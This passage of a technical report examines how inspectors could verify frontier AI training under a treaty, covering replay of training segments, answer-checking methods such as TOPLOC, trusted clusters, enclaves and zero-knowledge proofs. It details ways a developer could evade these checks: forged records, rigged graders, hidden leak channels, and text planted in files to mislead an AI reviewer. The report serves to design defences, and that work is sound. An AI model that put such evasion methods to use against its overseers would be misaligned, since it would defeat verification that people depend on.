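| Less precise storage of the model's working memory | 1,000–5,000 for the 8-billion-weight models |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand on matching hardware, but unreliable for the largest model when the hardware varied |

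These tests were set to flag 1 per cent of honest batches, which is too many for a treaty. Inspectors could reduce false alarms by testing more tokens, and a single long answer may contain thousands.

A few planted sentences would be harder to find, because they might barely change the average gap. In a related test, Karvonen and colleagues replaced 1 per cent of the model's chosen tokens with random picks from its most likely ones. The change was detectable from the average gap in one model but not always in the largest, where measures that gave more weight to rare, large gaps worked better.

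The developer also mustn't choose the seeds freely, or it could generate hundreds of answers to each question and keep whichever it wanted. An agreement could require a fixed formula that derives each seed from the round and the question.

Exactly repeatable arithmetic would simplify all of this. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that achieves this when generating answers on fixed types of chip, so an inspector only needs to check that two answers are identical.

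All these methods require the model's weights, so they expose as much as a replay does. The answers need protection too, because a thief who already had the base model might train it on one late batch of answers, about 160 megabytes of text for the example model, and recover most of what reinforcement learning added.

### Use in real training runs

Prime Intellect used TOPLOC because outside contributors' computers generated the answers. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, recording the values for TOPLOC slowed generation by about 1 per cent, and checking a random sample of the answers usually took less than a minute. If an answer failed, the system expelled the computer that sent it. A formula assigned problems to each computer based on its address and the round, so contributors couldn't pick easy ones. Prime Intellect also checked for answers that stopped suspiciously early and for signs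 that a smaller model had written the text.

Miahi and Belilovsky describe a second platform, grail, that also checks outside contributors' answers against the model's internal values. Token-DiFR is at an earlier stage, but Amodo, the engineering firm that wrote *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, is building a pilot that uses it.

Both platforms relied on a trusted trainer to check strangers' work. Under a treaty, the developer would control the trainer, the answers and the scores. Prime Intellect's checks required reported scores to fall within set limits, which would not stop a developer from giving high scores to whichever answers it wanted the model to imitate.

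### Answers from older weights

Many developers keep all their chips busy by generating answers and training on them at the same time, so the answers come from slightly out-of-date weights. In the INTELLECT-2 run, these weights were at least two steps old, partly because sending new weights to contributors took 14 minutes on average. Jaghouar and colleagues found that using weights up to four steps old did no harm in tests on a smaller model.

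The inspector can still replay the weight updates despite this delay, because the replay uses the recorded answers whatever their age. But to check an answer, the inspector must load the version of the weights that produced it, and sometimes there is more than one. In the system that *RollVerify* (2026) describes, generation stops once enough answers are complete, and the unfinished ones continue after the weights have changed. The record must then give the version for each part of an answer. A developer might misstate the version by a step or two without being caught, but this seems a minor deception, since neighbouring versions would produce much the same answers.

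The make-up of each batch is a bigger concern. It can depend on which answers finish first, and an inspector can't recompute that, so a developer could select answers that push the weights in a direction it wants. To limit this, an agreement could require the developer to hash each answer as soon as it is complete and to use the answers in the order they were hashed.

### Graders and tools

An inspector also has to check the scores, because a developer could rig the grader to reward a forbidden skill. The check is easiest when the grader is an ordinary program. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a run made about 200,000 calls to Dafny, a tool that checks whether code meets its specification. An inspector could rerun a sample of those calls with the same version of Dafny and compare the scores.

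Other graders are language models. *Thomson* (2026) reports that 32 chips ran a model as a judge throughout each stage of reinforcement learning. The record must include such a judge's weights, instructions and seeds, and the inspector can then check its verdicts in the same way as the answers. Baker and colleagues suggest that any model in large-scale use should have a declared training history, which could include judges. If the developer rents a judge from another company and never sees its weights, the inspector can't check its verdicts this way. An agreement might have to ban such judges in large runs.

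Tools raise a similar problem. An inspector can re-run a program in a saved copy of its original environment, but a web search may return different pages a month later, so the developer has to save each response for the replay. To show that it didn't invent the responses, the developer could compare them with hashes from a gateway like the one Cankaya and colleagues designed.

### Which defences against forgery remain

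When training data are made during the run, the most important defence lost is the rule that a seed computed from the dataset sets the order of all the data. Some of the other defences still work, at least in part.

| Defence | In reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights | The run starts from a trained model, so inspectors must check that model's own transcript |
| Seeded data order | Can cover the questions but not the answers |
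| Hashing data before training on it | Works one batch at a time |
| Limits on the structure of the training code | Still apply, and fit common reinforcement-learning methods |
| Accounting for chip time | Works if inspectors also check generation and grading |
| Looking for sudden changes in the weights | Should still expose a switch to a very different model |
| Memorisation tests | Doubtful |

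The memorisation tests are doubtful here because a model already predicts its own answers well, and reinforcement learning deliberately makes some of those answers less likely. Choi and colleagues tested the method only on pretraining.

To make up for the lost data order, Baker and colleagues suggest verifying that the developer doesn't generate data in a way that helps a forger. If a model or program made the data, the developer could hand over the program that produced them. Baker and colleagues warn that this program could be malicious, so inspectors would have to audit it too.

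They also suggest making outputs depend on a value the inspector supplies, for example by changing the sampling seed. In reinforcement learning, the inspector could send a new random number before each round, and the developer would have to use it in the seeds for that round's answers. A developer who had already trained a forbidden model couldn't prepare a complete set of answers leading to it in advance, because the seeds for later rounds wouldn't exist yet.

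## How much of the weights a replay exposes, and clusters both sides trust

Replaying a segment from late in a run requires loading all of the model's weights at that point, which are nearly the finished model. Drawing fewer segments reduces the computing needed much more than it reduces this exposure. If an inspector draws s segments at random, the latest one starts on average s/(s + 1) of the way through the run. A thief who copied that checkpoint could then do only the remaining training to get the finished model.

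| Segments drawn from 1,000 | Computing needed for the replays | Average position of the latest one | Training left for a thief to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 154,000 chip-days | 98% of the way through | 2% |
| 10 | 26,000 chip-days | 91% | 9% |
| 1 | 2,600 chip-days | 50% | 50% |

Cutting the draws from 59 to 10 reduces the computing by five-sixths, but the thief still gets a model that is about nine-tenths trained. Even a single draw has a one in ten chance of landing in the last tenth of the run.

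### Ways to open less of the model

The inspector could replay only early segments. If every draw came from the first tenth of the run, a thief would get a model that still needed nine-tenths of its training. But the developer would know that nobody would check the rest, so it could add forbidden data after that point or switch to a different run. The inspector would also have confirmed only a tenth of the declared computing.

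Another option is to replay only part of the model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes checking one block of layers at a time. The checker loads that block's weights and optimizer state, along with its recorded inputs and outputs and the gradient that came back from the layers above. With these, the checker can recompute the block's output and weight updates without the other layers. If the example model had 100 equal layers, one layer's share of the 14 TB checkpoint would be 140 GB, and nobody could run the model from that alone.

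However, the edge values take up a lot of space. If each token passes between layers as 16,000 numbers of 2 bytes each, the three sets of values for one layer take about 1 TB per training step, or 1,400 TB for a segment of 1,500 steps, the size of 100 full checkpoints. Checking only a few steps would reduce this. A match also shows less than a full replay does, because the recorded inputs to a middle layer might not have come from the declared data. Repeated draws also weaken the protection. If each of 59 draws picked a layer at random, the inspector would see the weights of about 45 different layers, though from different moments in training. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, even this partial check runs inside a protected part of a processor.

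The two sides could also wait to check the run until the model is out of date. A year's delay might make the weights much less valuable commercially, but a developer that broke the rules could use its forbidden model during that year. Waiting also wouldn't work for an agreement that requires a verdict before release. Even after the delay, the weights may not be out of date. If OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on one pretrained model, as SemiAnalysis reported, then a delayed check of that model's pretraining run would have exposed the base of a current product. The code and settings may also contain methods that the developer still uses.

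These options could reduce the exposure in a limited agreement, such as one that covers only the early part of training. But an inspector who wants evidence about an entire recent run needs some way to compute with the late weights.

### Using the weights without showing them

A computer can use the weights in a replay without the inspector seeing them. Choi and colleagues assume the inspector is trusted with all the files, so they don't need to hide the weights. In Shavit's plan, the files go into a trusted cluster, and the inspector sees only its output. The inspector must be confident that the cluster computes correctly, and the developer must be confident that it leaks nothing.

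Shavit sets out the procedure in an appendix:

1. The developer gives the inspector hashes of the settings, data and checkpoints for each run, along with the snapshot hashes that its chips logged.
2. The inspector chooses which segments to replay, and which other parts of the record to examine, such as a random sample of the training data.
3. The inspector enters the hashes of the chosen files into the cluster, and the developer loads the files themselves.
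4. The cluster hashes the files and confirms that they match.
5. The cluster starts from the first checkpoint, repeats the segment's training steps, and measures how far the result is from the recorded weights or from the slice that a chip logged.
6. If every check succeeds, the cluster reports "passed". Otherwise it reports "failed", and an investigation follows.
7. After a pass, the inspector uses the cluster to check the rules themselves, for example by running agreed tests on the finished model.

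The last step means the finished weights may have to enter the cluster even if the inspector replays no late segments. Any agreement that limits what a finished model can do requires somewhere to test the model, so the cluster would be useful even without replay. Shavit compares the cluster to the secure data centres that the US Census Bureau runs, where researchers can work with confidential records.

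The replay runs the developer's training code, which a dishonest developer might write to interfere with the comparison. A separate program that both sides have read should therefore check the hashes, measure the distance and output the verdict.

### What can still leak

A cluster that reports only "passed" or "failed" still gives away a little information, and so do the arrangements around it.

| Source of the leak | What it could give away | Possible safeguard |
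|---|---|---|
| The verdict | Up to one bit each time, the answer to one yes-or-no question | Give one verdict for the whole inspection |
| The time the verdict takes | The rough amount of computing in a segment | Release verdicts at fixed or random times |
| Distances between checkpoints | How fast the weights moved, and so hints about the learning rate | Compare the distances inside the cluster |
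| Size of the files and the cluster | The rough size of the model | Pad the files and use a standard cluster |
| The inspector's test program | Anything it can read and hide in its results | Let the developer review it, and restrict what it can read and report |
| Radio waves, sound and power lines | Anything a hidden transmitter can encode | Shield the room and filter the power supply |
| Data left on the chips or drives | Weights, code and training data | Use no permanent storage, and overwrite the memory |

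Shavit's plan creates one of these leaks if the developer reports the distances between checkpoints to help the inspector choose segments. The inspector can avoid this leak by choosing segments at random.

The inspector's test program is harder to deal with. If the inspector keeps its tests secret, the program could include an instruction such as "fail if this weight is positive". Copying the example model's 2 TB of 16-bit weights this way would take 16 trillion verdicts, but far fewer would reveal whether the developer uses a particular training method. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the length of the output and letting the test program run the model without reading individual weights. They also point out that a developer who knows the tests can work out the results in advance. An honest developer would then expect a "pass", and the inspector would learn nothing else from that result.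 An unexpected "fail" would be a reason to examine the inspector's program as well as the developer's record.

Some rules call for judgement, for instance about whether a dataset contains weapons research. A human expert who read the files would remember some of their contents, so an AI model could read them instead. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya from MIRI, describes a protocol in which a model reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits each answer to two bits. However, the developer could plant text in its files to mislead the model, and an inspector who never sees the files might not find out.

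Hidden transmitters are a greater threat to short secrets than to the weights. Cankaya thinks that keeping such channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, the example model's weights would take about 500 years to leak, but 10,000 characters of optimizer code would take 80 seconds. Cankaya therefore warns that even a few bits could matter for a cluster that contains the inspector's own programmable machines, and that its defences have to be stricter than those around the developer's ordinary servers. Stricter defences are more practical when the cluster is small.

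Shavit would have the developer confirm that the cluster has no permanent storage. If the cluster needs drives, the developer must be sure that nothing stays on them. One way to test this is to fill the whole memory with random numbers and then ask for a random sample of them back. A machine that had secretly kept other data wouldn't have room for all the numbers. Cankaya estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their drives. Cankaya also lists data left in hard-to-erase parts of a drive as an unsolved problem.

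### Who guards the cluster, and where it stands

The simplest solution would be for both sides to buy chips they trust. Without such chips, they can divide the work of guarding the cluster. In Baker and colleagues' arrangement, the inspector supplies, physically secures and operates the chips, so it can trust the result. The developer controls the space around them. Its guards block cables and radio signals, search the operators for storage devices as they leave, and check that the screens show only what they should. The developer's information then could not get out even if the inspector's chips had hidden functions.

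This still depends on people such as guards, who could take bribes. Baker and colleagues reply that a developer already runs this risk in its own data centres. That is true of bribery by outsiders, but a trusted cluster also regularly brings in foreign staff and equipment that the developer wouldn't otherwise let near its best model. Scher and Thiergart suggest using staff who live on site and have little contact with the outside world.

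The choice of site affects which side takes more of the risk.

**If the cluster is on the developer's premises**, the files never have to leave the building, even in encrypted form, which is why Cankaya prefers this option for protecting secrets. The inspector has more to worry about, because its machines sit in a building the developer controls, possibly for months between visits. It would need cameras, seals and perhaps permanent guards. A developer with many data centres would also need a cluster in each one, or a secure way to move files between them, and every extra cluster is another place where something could leak.

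A single well-guarded building in a neutral country could serve many inspections, and neither side would control it. But the developer would have to send its checkpoints there. A replay of 59 segments from the example run could need up to 118 checkpoints, or about 1,650 TB, which would fill 59 drives of 28 TB each. Encryption would protect the data in transit if the developer kept the keys and entered them only inside the building. Both sides would also have to watch the host country.

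Shavit suggests having a third party run the site if there is one both sides trust, and using joint oversight if there isn't. An international agency could build up experience and treat every developer alike. But it would also hold the leading models of several countries in turn, which would make it a very attractive target for spies.

For two rival governments, the developer's premises look like the most realistic place to start running replays. If one inspection misses cheating, the next might catch it, but a developer can't undo the copying of its weights, so it will probably insist on keeping the files on site.

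### How large the cluster has to be

The cluster must have enough memory to hold the model while it trains. Signal65's *Dell PowerEdge XE9680 H200 Cluster with Dell 400GbE Networking* (2025) describes eight servers with 64 of Nvidia's H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of fast memory. Together the chips hold about 9 TB, too little for one of the example model's 14 TB checkpoints. The checkpoint alone needs 100 chips, and a replay also needs space for gradients and intermediate results. Two such clusters, with 128 chips and 18 TB, might just be enough.

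A cluster of 128 H200s would take more than three years to replay 59 of the example run's 1,000 segments, compared with 150 days on 1,024 chips, if an H200 does as much useful work as the H100s assumed for that run. Saving checkpoints more often would shorten the segments. With 10,000 segments, the 59 replays would take about four months on 128 chips, and with 100,000 they would take 12 days. The developer would then have to store a hundred times as many checkpoints as with 1,000 segments, but the two sides would have only 16 servers to guard instead of 128. That may be worth the extra drives, since the cluster must keep foreign spies out and foreign equipment in.

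Shavit suggests a separate trusted cluster for each type of training chip, to avoid compatibility problems, but admits that keeping these clusters working "may prove quite challenging". New chips come out often, and the inspector would need a vetted set of each.

Shavit also sketches an alternative in which the developer does more of the computing. The inspector would ask follow-up questions about a segment, such as requesting extra checkpoints between its start and end, each with a lower loss than the one before. An honest developer could recompute these in its own data centre, while a forger might have no consistent answer. A small neutral cluster would then check the answers confidentially, without repeating the training. He offers this as a direction for research and doesn't show that forgers would fail such questions.

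### MIRI's design with three separate clusters

Cankaya's draft assumes that rival states will never agree on a trustworthy processor. Each state would distrust any chip it hadn't made and assembled at home, even after inspecting it. The design therefore uses at least three small clusters, one trusted by the developer, one by the inspector and one by a third party. They would have different hardware, software and suppliers, and would all be inside the developer's data centre, isolated from the outside.

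When the inspector challenges part of the record, the developer supplies the files, and optical splitters send the same data to all three clusters. Each cluster checks the files against their hashes, repeats the computation and produces its own verdict. A verdict is released only if the clusters agree. To pass off a false record, the developer would have to corrupt the inspector's cluster as well as its own. If the inspector's cluster put stolen data in its output, that output wouldn't match the others and wouldn't be released.

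The inspector could still hide a message in the brightness or timing of the light that carries a genuine verdict. To prevent this, the developer's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and back, then sends the new light out at a random or scheduled time. A splitter returns a copy to the inspector's machine, which checks that the developer hasn't changed the verdict. Both sides need to inspect only the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures, none of which contains a processor. They can remove any of these parts without warning and take it to a laboratory.

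A full replay needs fast chips, which are too complicated for most countries to make themselves. Cankaya proposes giving each party two machines. The first is simple enough for the party to build and check itself. It sends the inputs to the second, a fast commercial machine, but withholds the developer's declared result. The fast machine returns its own result, and the simple one compares it with the declared one. A rigged fast machine could return a wrong result, but it couldn't fake a match without access to the declared result. The developer might hide that result in the files it supplies, so the inspector would still need the checks on data and code.

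The three clusters could disagree even if all are honest, because rounding differences might let a result close to the threshold pass on one cluster and fail on another. Cankaya proposes recording enough detail about the original calculation for other hardware to reproduce it exactly, and has demonstrated this by emulation for answers from a 4-billion-weight model, but not for training. A dishonest cluster can also cause a disagreement on purpose, and each such fault leaks one bit. The two sides would agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

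Applying the design to a training run would take much more work. The draft follows a single request to a trained model from start to finish, and its evidence comes from taps on the network links around a group of servers. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange gradients, so the tapped boundary would have to surround the whole training cluster, or the taps would have to handle very fast internal links. Cankaya thinks the checking clusters could fit in as few as three server racks. That seems plausible for checking answers, but three clusters that could each replay the example run would need at least 300 H200s just to hold the checkpoint, and would triple the computing for every segment.

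### What engineers have built so far

Nobody has yet shown the complete design working, and Cankaya presents it as a draft for others to criticise. Some of the simpler parts look affordable. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya puts the upfront cost of taps between a data centre and the outside world at less than 0.01 per cent of the site's cost, but expects taps inside the data centre to be harder.

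Amodo's pilot, which combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s, is the closest thing to a working trusted cluster. Because DiFR checks a model's answers, the pilot should give useful evidence about capturing data, matching it to hashes and recomputing a sample, but not about replaying training steps or moving full checkpoints with their optimizer state. Amodo says it is still building the system and gives no results. It is also working on packet hashing, power measurements and memory wiping.

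Independent attacks on such systems will matter as much as demonstrations that they work. Amodo's article also describes a testbed at Lucid Computing, a start-up, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods on racks of H100 servers. The attackers control the test plan and publish their results, including failures. This is a good arrangement because a company selling a security system has little reason to publicise its weaknesses.

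### Whether rival states could trust shared hardware

Nuclear arms control specialists have faced a similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead, and the owner doesn't want to reveal its design. Cankaya describes two systems built for this, CIVET and TRIS, which analyse radiation from the object. CIVET reveals only whether the object passes, and it uses simple hardware and software that both sides develop together. But comparing a radiation measurement with a template takes very little computing, and Cankaya says three decades of work on jointly trusted electronics succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

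AI chips are at the other extreme, with billions of parts and a supply chain of many companies. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can plant a hidden fault in a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any components. This change is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Taking apart a random sample of chips, as Baker and colleagues suggest, would catch cruder tampering but might miss this. An attacker can also practice in secret on a copy of the cluster and wait to attack until the method works reliably.

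Scher and Thiergart nevertheless rate a mutually trusted data centre as moderately feasible and one to six years away. They think it would be hard for both sides to trust existing chips, but that limits on outgoing data and staff contact could largely make up for this. These measures require more political will than new technology. Baker and colleagues also list building trusted clusters among the open challenges.

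A cluster of jointly vetted chips fails if either side has hidden something in them. Guarded rooms and separate clusters allow for compromised chips, but depend on walls, cables and guards that people know how to inspect. For rivals such as the United States and China, the second approach looks more promising, mainly because each side can check its own protection without relying on the other's engineers. The developer still has to let its rival's machines load a nearly finished model, and no published test shows that a room full of such machines can stop even a few thousand bits from leaking.

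## Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs in place of disclosure

The developer might be able to keep the weights on its own hardware and send out only evidence that a replay succeeded, instead of loading the weights onto a trusted cluster. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs could make this possible. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps its contents secret and can sign a statement of what code it ran. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a computation was correct, and it reveals nothing else about the computation's inputs.

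### How an enclave vouches for a replay

The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each processor and gives everyone the means to check its signatures. A replay could then work like this:

1. The developer loads a replay program that both sides have read, and the processor hashes it.
2. The inspector sends a new random number and the hashes of the files for the chosen segment.
3. The program checks the developer's files against those hashes, replays the segment and reaches a verdict.
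4. The processor signs the program's hash, the random number and the verdict. The random number shows that the statement is not left over from an earlier replay.

Enclaves usually protect a customer's data from the company that owns the machine. Here the developer owns both the machine and the secrets, so the enclave mainly needs to stop the developer from faking the verdict. If the developer broke into the enclave, it would learn nothing new about its own model, but the inspector could no longer trust the signed statements.

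Enclaves also have little memory and run slowly. The tests in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, from March 2026, used Intel processors with 16 gigabytes of protected memory. Training a small image model entirely inside the enclave took 31 times as long as training it outside, and the larger models did not fit. The scheme therefore trains on ordinary AI chips and uses the enclave only to replay blocks of a few layers for a few steps each. Neighbouring blocks share the values recorded at their edges, which links every block to the starting weights and the client's data. The client receives hashes and verdicts but not the weights.

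The table gives results for fine-tuning two language models on 2,048 examples.

| Model | Block size | Extra training time | Data stored | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 2 layers, 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 layers, 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 layers, 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 layers, 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 s |

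These tests used a simple optimizer that keeps no running averages. With a common variant of Adam and medium-sized blocks, the extra training time for Llama rose from 21 to 33 per cent.

The Llama run has about 64 of the larger blocks. Checking them all in one enclave would take about 80 minutes, compared with 74 seconds for the training. If the same ratio held for the example run, checking one of 100 layers for a single step would take about a day. That layer would also need 140 gigabytes, nearly nine times the memory of the test enclave. Some AI chips now have their own enclaves, but according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current versions are generally not practical for training or running the largest models at scale.

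Sampling blocks, like sampling segments, can miss small changes. The researchers calculate that checking 5 per cent of the blocks would have a 99 per cent chance of catching a company that skipped half the training steps, but that checking half the blocks would have only a 50 per cent chance of catching one that altered a tenth of the weights at a single step.

### Signed records without special hardware

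Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses, from September 2026, also produces signed statements, but from software instead of an enclave. At every training step, a program running alongside combines the weights in fixed random proportions to make a short fingerprint, which it records with hashes of the data and the optimizer's state. A random draw then determines whether it replays the step immediately, so the developer doesn't have to store a long series of checkpoints.

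Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights and replayed 1 per cent of the steps. In the largest test, on two chips, training took at most 19 per cent longer and used at most 11 per cent more memory. The system also detected secretly added data, which memorisation tests miss.

Drawing single steps instead of long segments makes the check finer. If the program replays 1 per cent of steps, it has a 95 per cent chance of replaying at least one of 300 bad steps. In the example run, 300 steps cover 3 billion tokens, or a fifth of one long segment. The replays would take about 26,000 chip-days, a sixth of the computing needed to replay 59 long segments.

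However, the recording program runs on the developer's machines and holds the signing keys. Liu and Sharma hide the keys by scrambling the program's code, and assume that the developer can't copy, imitate or alter the program. Neither side then has to trust a chip maker. The system is meant to make published research easier to trust, and few researchers would go to the trouble of taking the program apart to fake a result. Under a treaty, though, a state could assign a team of engineers to do it, so the scrambled code looks like weaker protection than a good enclave.

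The inspector also needs the complete starting state and the final checkpoint. The starting state reveals little if the weights come from a public seed, but the final checkpoint is what the developer wants to protect. The developer would need an enclave or a trusted cluster for the comparison that uses the final checkpoint.

### When a state owns the machine

A state that wants to cheat can open the processors in its own data centre, and *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Signed statements from those processors are therefore unlikely to be enough on their own. An attacker who extracts one processor's key can sign a "passed" verdict for a replay that never ran. The manufacturer could do the same, so a Chinese inspector relying on Intel chips would have to trust an American company's keys.

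Participants at the workshop suggested sealed enclosures that record tampering, open hardware designs that both sides can inspect, and outside sensors that measure power use. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a security processor to each AI chip, and agree that existing commercial designs would often not be secure enough. Rival blocs could design the processor together and justify every choice, or each could make its own version, with the device locking if the two gave different results. Each bloc could also build one of several nested protective enclosures.

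Aarne and Petrie would have inspectors watch the factories and examine about one finished device in 1,000. If a cheat got 1,000 doctored devices into production, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one. But faking replays might take only a few doctored devices, and with ten the chance falls to 1 per cent.

Because replay needs relatively few enclaves, inspectors could examine a much larger share of them, or supply and guard them all. The result would be a trusted cluster with an extra layer of protection. Enclaves alone may be enough for a regulator that is checking a domestic company and trusts the chip maker.

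### One training step as a zero-knowledge proof

Suppose a model has a single weight, 2, and predicts an answer by multiplying its input by that weight. The training example has an input of 3 and a correct answer of 5, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1. One gradient step then works as follows:

prediction = 2 × 3 = 6

error = 6 − 5 = 1

gradient = 1 × 3 = 3

new weight = 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7

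The developer publishes salted hashes of the old weight, the example and the new weight. It then proves that the hashed numbers satisfy the four equations. To do this, its software rewrites the equations in a form of whole-number arithmetic and combines them using random numbers that the developer can't choose. If any equation were false, the combined result would almost certainly fail the inspector's check.

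The inspector learns that one correct step led from the old weight to the new one, but not what the weights or the example were. The proof of the next step starts from the hash of the new weight, 1.7, so the proofs form a chain from the first weights to the last.

Real training steps contain sums with huge numbers of terms. The sumcheck method can prove a sum of about a billion terms in 30 short rounds, each halving the number of terms left. For functions that are awkward to write as simple arithmetic, the developer proves that each input-output pair it used appears in an agreed table.

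Most earlier proofs hide the data and weights but not the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that this procedure, often a trade secret, is built into the public program that checks the proof.

### What proofs have cost so far

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026), by the ReplayAudit researchers, reviews the computing demands of zero-knowledge proofs. AI chips are built to multiply short, rounded numbers, while proofs use exact whole-number arithmetic with longer numbers. The developer must also account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-weight model used about 2.9 TB of memory in total, which fitted on one chip only because the software handled one layer at a time.

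The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) credits Garg and colleagues with defining zero-knowledge proofs of training. It credits a later system, Kaizen, with making it more practical to combine proofs of many steps. *zkDL* (2023) presented its method as the first for deep learning. The table gives reported times for zkDL and several newer systems. The tests used different hardware and settings, so the times aren't directly comparable.

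| System | What the proof covers | Model size | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | One training step | 10 million weights | Under 1 second |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step that trains a small set of added weights | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes |
| VFT | One fine-tuning step | Not reported | 17–31 seconds |
| VeriDP | Privacy rules applied during a training step | Up to 11 million | 0.3–8.5 seconds per example |
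| zkLLMPoT | A checkpoint's loss on a text the auditor chose | 1–13 billion | 41–131 seconds |

Unlike the others, the proof in the last row covers a checkpoint's performance, not the steps that produced it. The times in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) are sums of separate measurements for each operation, not timings of complete proofs. Proofs of performance could in principle supply memorisation scores without opening any checkpoints. But at 131 seconds per 512-token text for a model with 13 billion weights, a sample of 5 million tokens would take one chip about two weeks, and larger models would take longer.

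VeriLoRA's proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning steps they cover. At that rate, proving the whole example run would take 10,000 chips about 700 years. Proving one step would take about 1,700 chip-days, less than the 2,600 needed to replay a long segment of 1,500 steps. An inspector could therefore sample a few single steps and ask for their proofs. But ordinary training would probably be harder to prove than VeriLoRA's fine-tuning, because it changes every weight. Baker and colleagues estimate the slowdown for training at about 500,000 times.

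These systems also convert the model's numbers to a simpler format first, so the calculation they prove differs slightly from the one AI chips normally do.

### A proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), argue that a different design could avoid most of these costs. It has five stages:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and a private specification, which lists every operation in a training step and the order of the additions.
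2. The inspector picks random items from the dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification.
3. The main run uses exactly repeatable arithmetic. At every step, the developer publishes hashes of six sets of values from each layer, while taps on the cables hash the traffic between servers.
4. Once the record is complete, the inspector reveals a random number that it committed to before the run. This number determines which steps, layers and values to check.
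5. The developer repeats those calculations on its own chips and proves that they follow the specification and match the hashes, including those from the taps where the values crossed the network.

The proofs come from a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a general-purpose system that runs a program and proves that it ran correctly. The checking program is public, but the specification stays private. The inspector can work out the number of layers and the model's approximate size, but not the rest of the design.

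The proof covers the chips' real arithmetic, including rounding, which takes about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition. To reduce the work, it checks only 4,605 randomly chosen results from most matrix multiplications. If at least 1 per cent of the results are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about 1 in 10²⁰. This sampling cuts the work about 82,000-fold and accounts for more of the reduction than faster proofs do.

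Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate costs for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, assuming a training budget of $100 million. Proving one full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost $14,000, while proving a single operation would take 20 seconds and cost $12. They suggest checking 10,000 single operations, 600 partial layers or short runs of layers, and ten full steps, for a total of $326,000. Training itself would cost 2 to 10 per cent more, mainly because exactly repeatable arithmetic is slower.

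The $326,000 mix is much weaker than the paper's main security calculation, which assumes 1,000 sampled steps. If 1 per cent of the steps are false, a sample of 1,000 would miss all of them only about once in 23,000 attempts, but proving that many full steps would cost about $14 million. The mix's ten full-step draws would include a false step less than 10 per cent of the time. Its smaller checks could help, but only if they land on an operation where the record goes wrong. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that the design would probably miss a single altered step.

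Checking a limit on total computing should be easier. Each proof can include a running total and show that it is below the ceiling. In the example run, each step would add 6 × 10¹⁹ operations. A developer that trained a wider model than it declared would fail the check when it opened its starting weights, and extra steps would show up as extra traffic on the taps. If the developer secretly used twice the declared data, seven random checks of the training inputs would catch it 99 per cent of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these checks would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

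### Measured results and open problems

Only part of the estimate rests on measurements.

| Part of the design | What the researchers measured | What they project |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly repeatable arithmetic | 1.6–8.2% slower for a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s | The same range for 405 billion weights |
| Hashing during training | 1.6–3.3% slower with a test routine | 0.5–1.5% slower |
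| Proofs of training steps | None; they worked through a small example on paper | Seven hours per full step on 1,024 chips |
| Network taps | No working device | Hashing at 400 gigabits a second or more |

The slowdown from repeatable arithmetic grew with the length of the texts, from 1.6 per cent at 2,048 tokens to 8.2 per cent at 8,192. The tests left out a common way of dividing each layer among the chips in a server. The available repeatable settings for that method cut communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent, and the researchers propose writing new software to avoid this loss. They admit that the proving speed they assume may be optimistic.

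They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or around mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips. That depends on progress on 13 open problems:

| Area | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Proofs | 1. Find a faster way to check rounded matrix multiplication. 2. Cut the 90 equations per multiplication and addition to 30–50. 3. Prove the gradient calculation for a language model with at least a million weights. |
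| Repeatable arithmetic | 4. Cut the slowdown in the attention layers' backward pass from 23–82% to under 5%. 5. Describe each type of chip's arithmetic automatically. |
| Evidence from hardware | 6. Build an open, tamper-evident network tap. 7. Match network traffic to the model's values. 8. Observe traffic between chips inside a server. 9. Distinguish chip faults from cheating. |
| Other kinds of training | 10. Cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. 11. Cover reinforcement learning. 12. Cover runs spread over several data centres. |
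| Software | 13. Convert ordinary training code into the specification. |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the third problem the riskiest, because failing to solve it would mean redesigning the protocol. Even if they solve it on schedule, the first version will leave out mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, both increasingly important in frontier training. The 36-month estimate is therefore best read as a research target, and a treaty negotiated before 2029 couldn't depend on it.

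### What a valid proof leaves open

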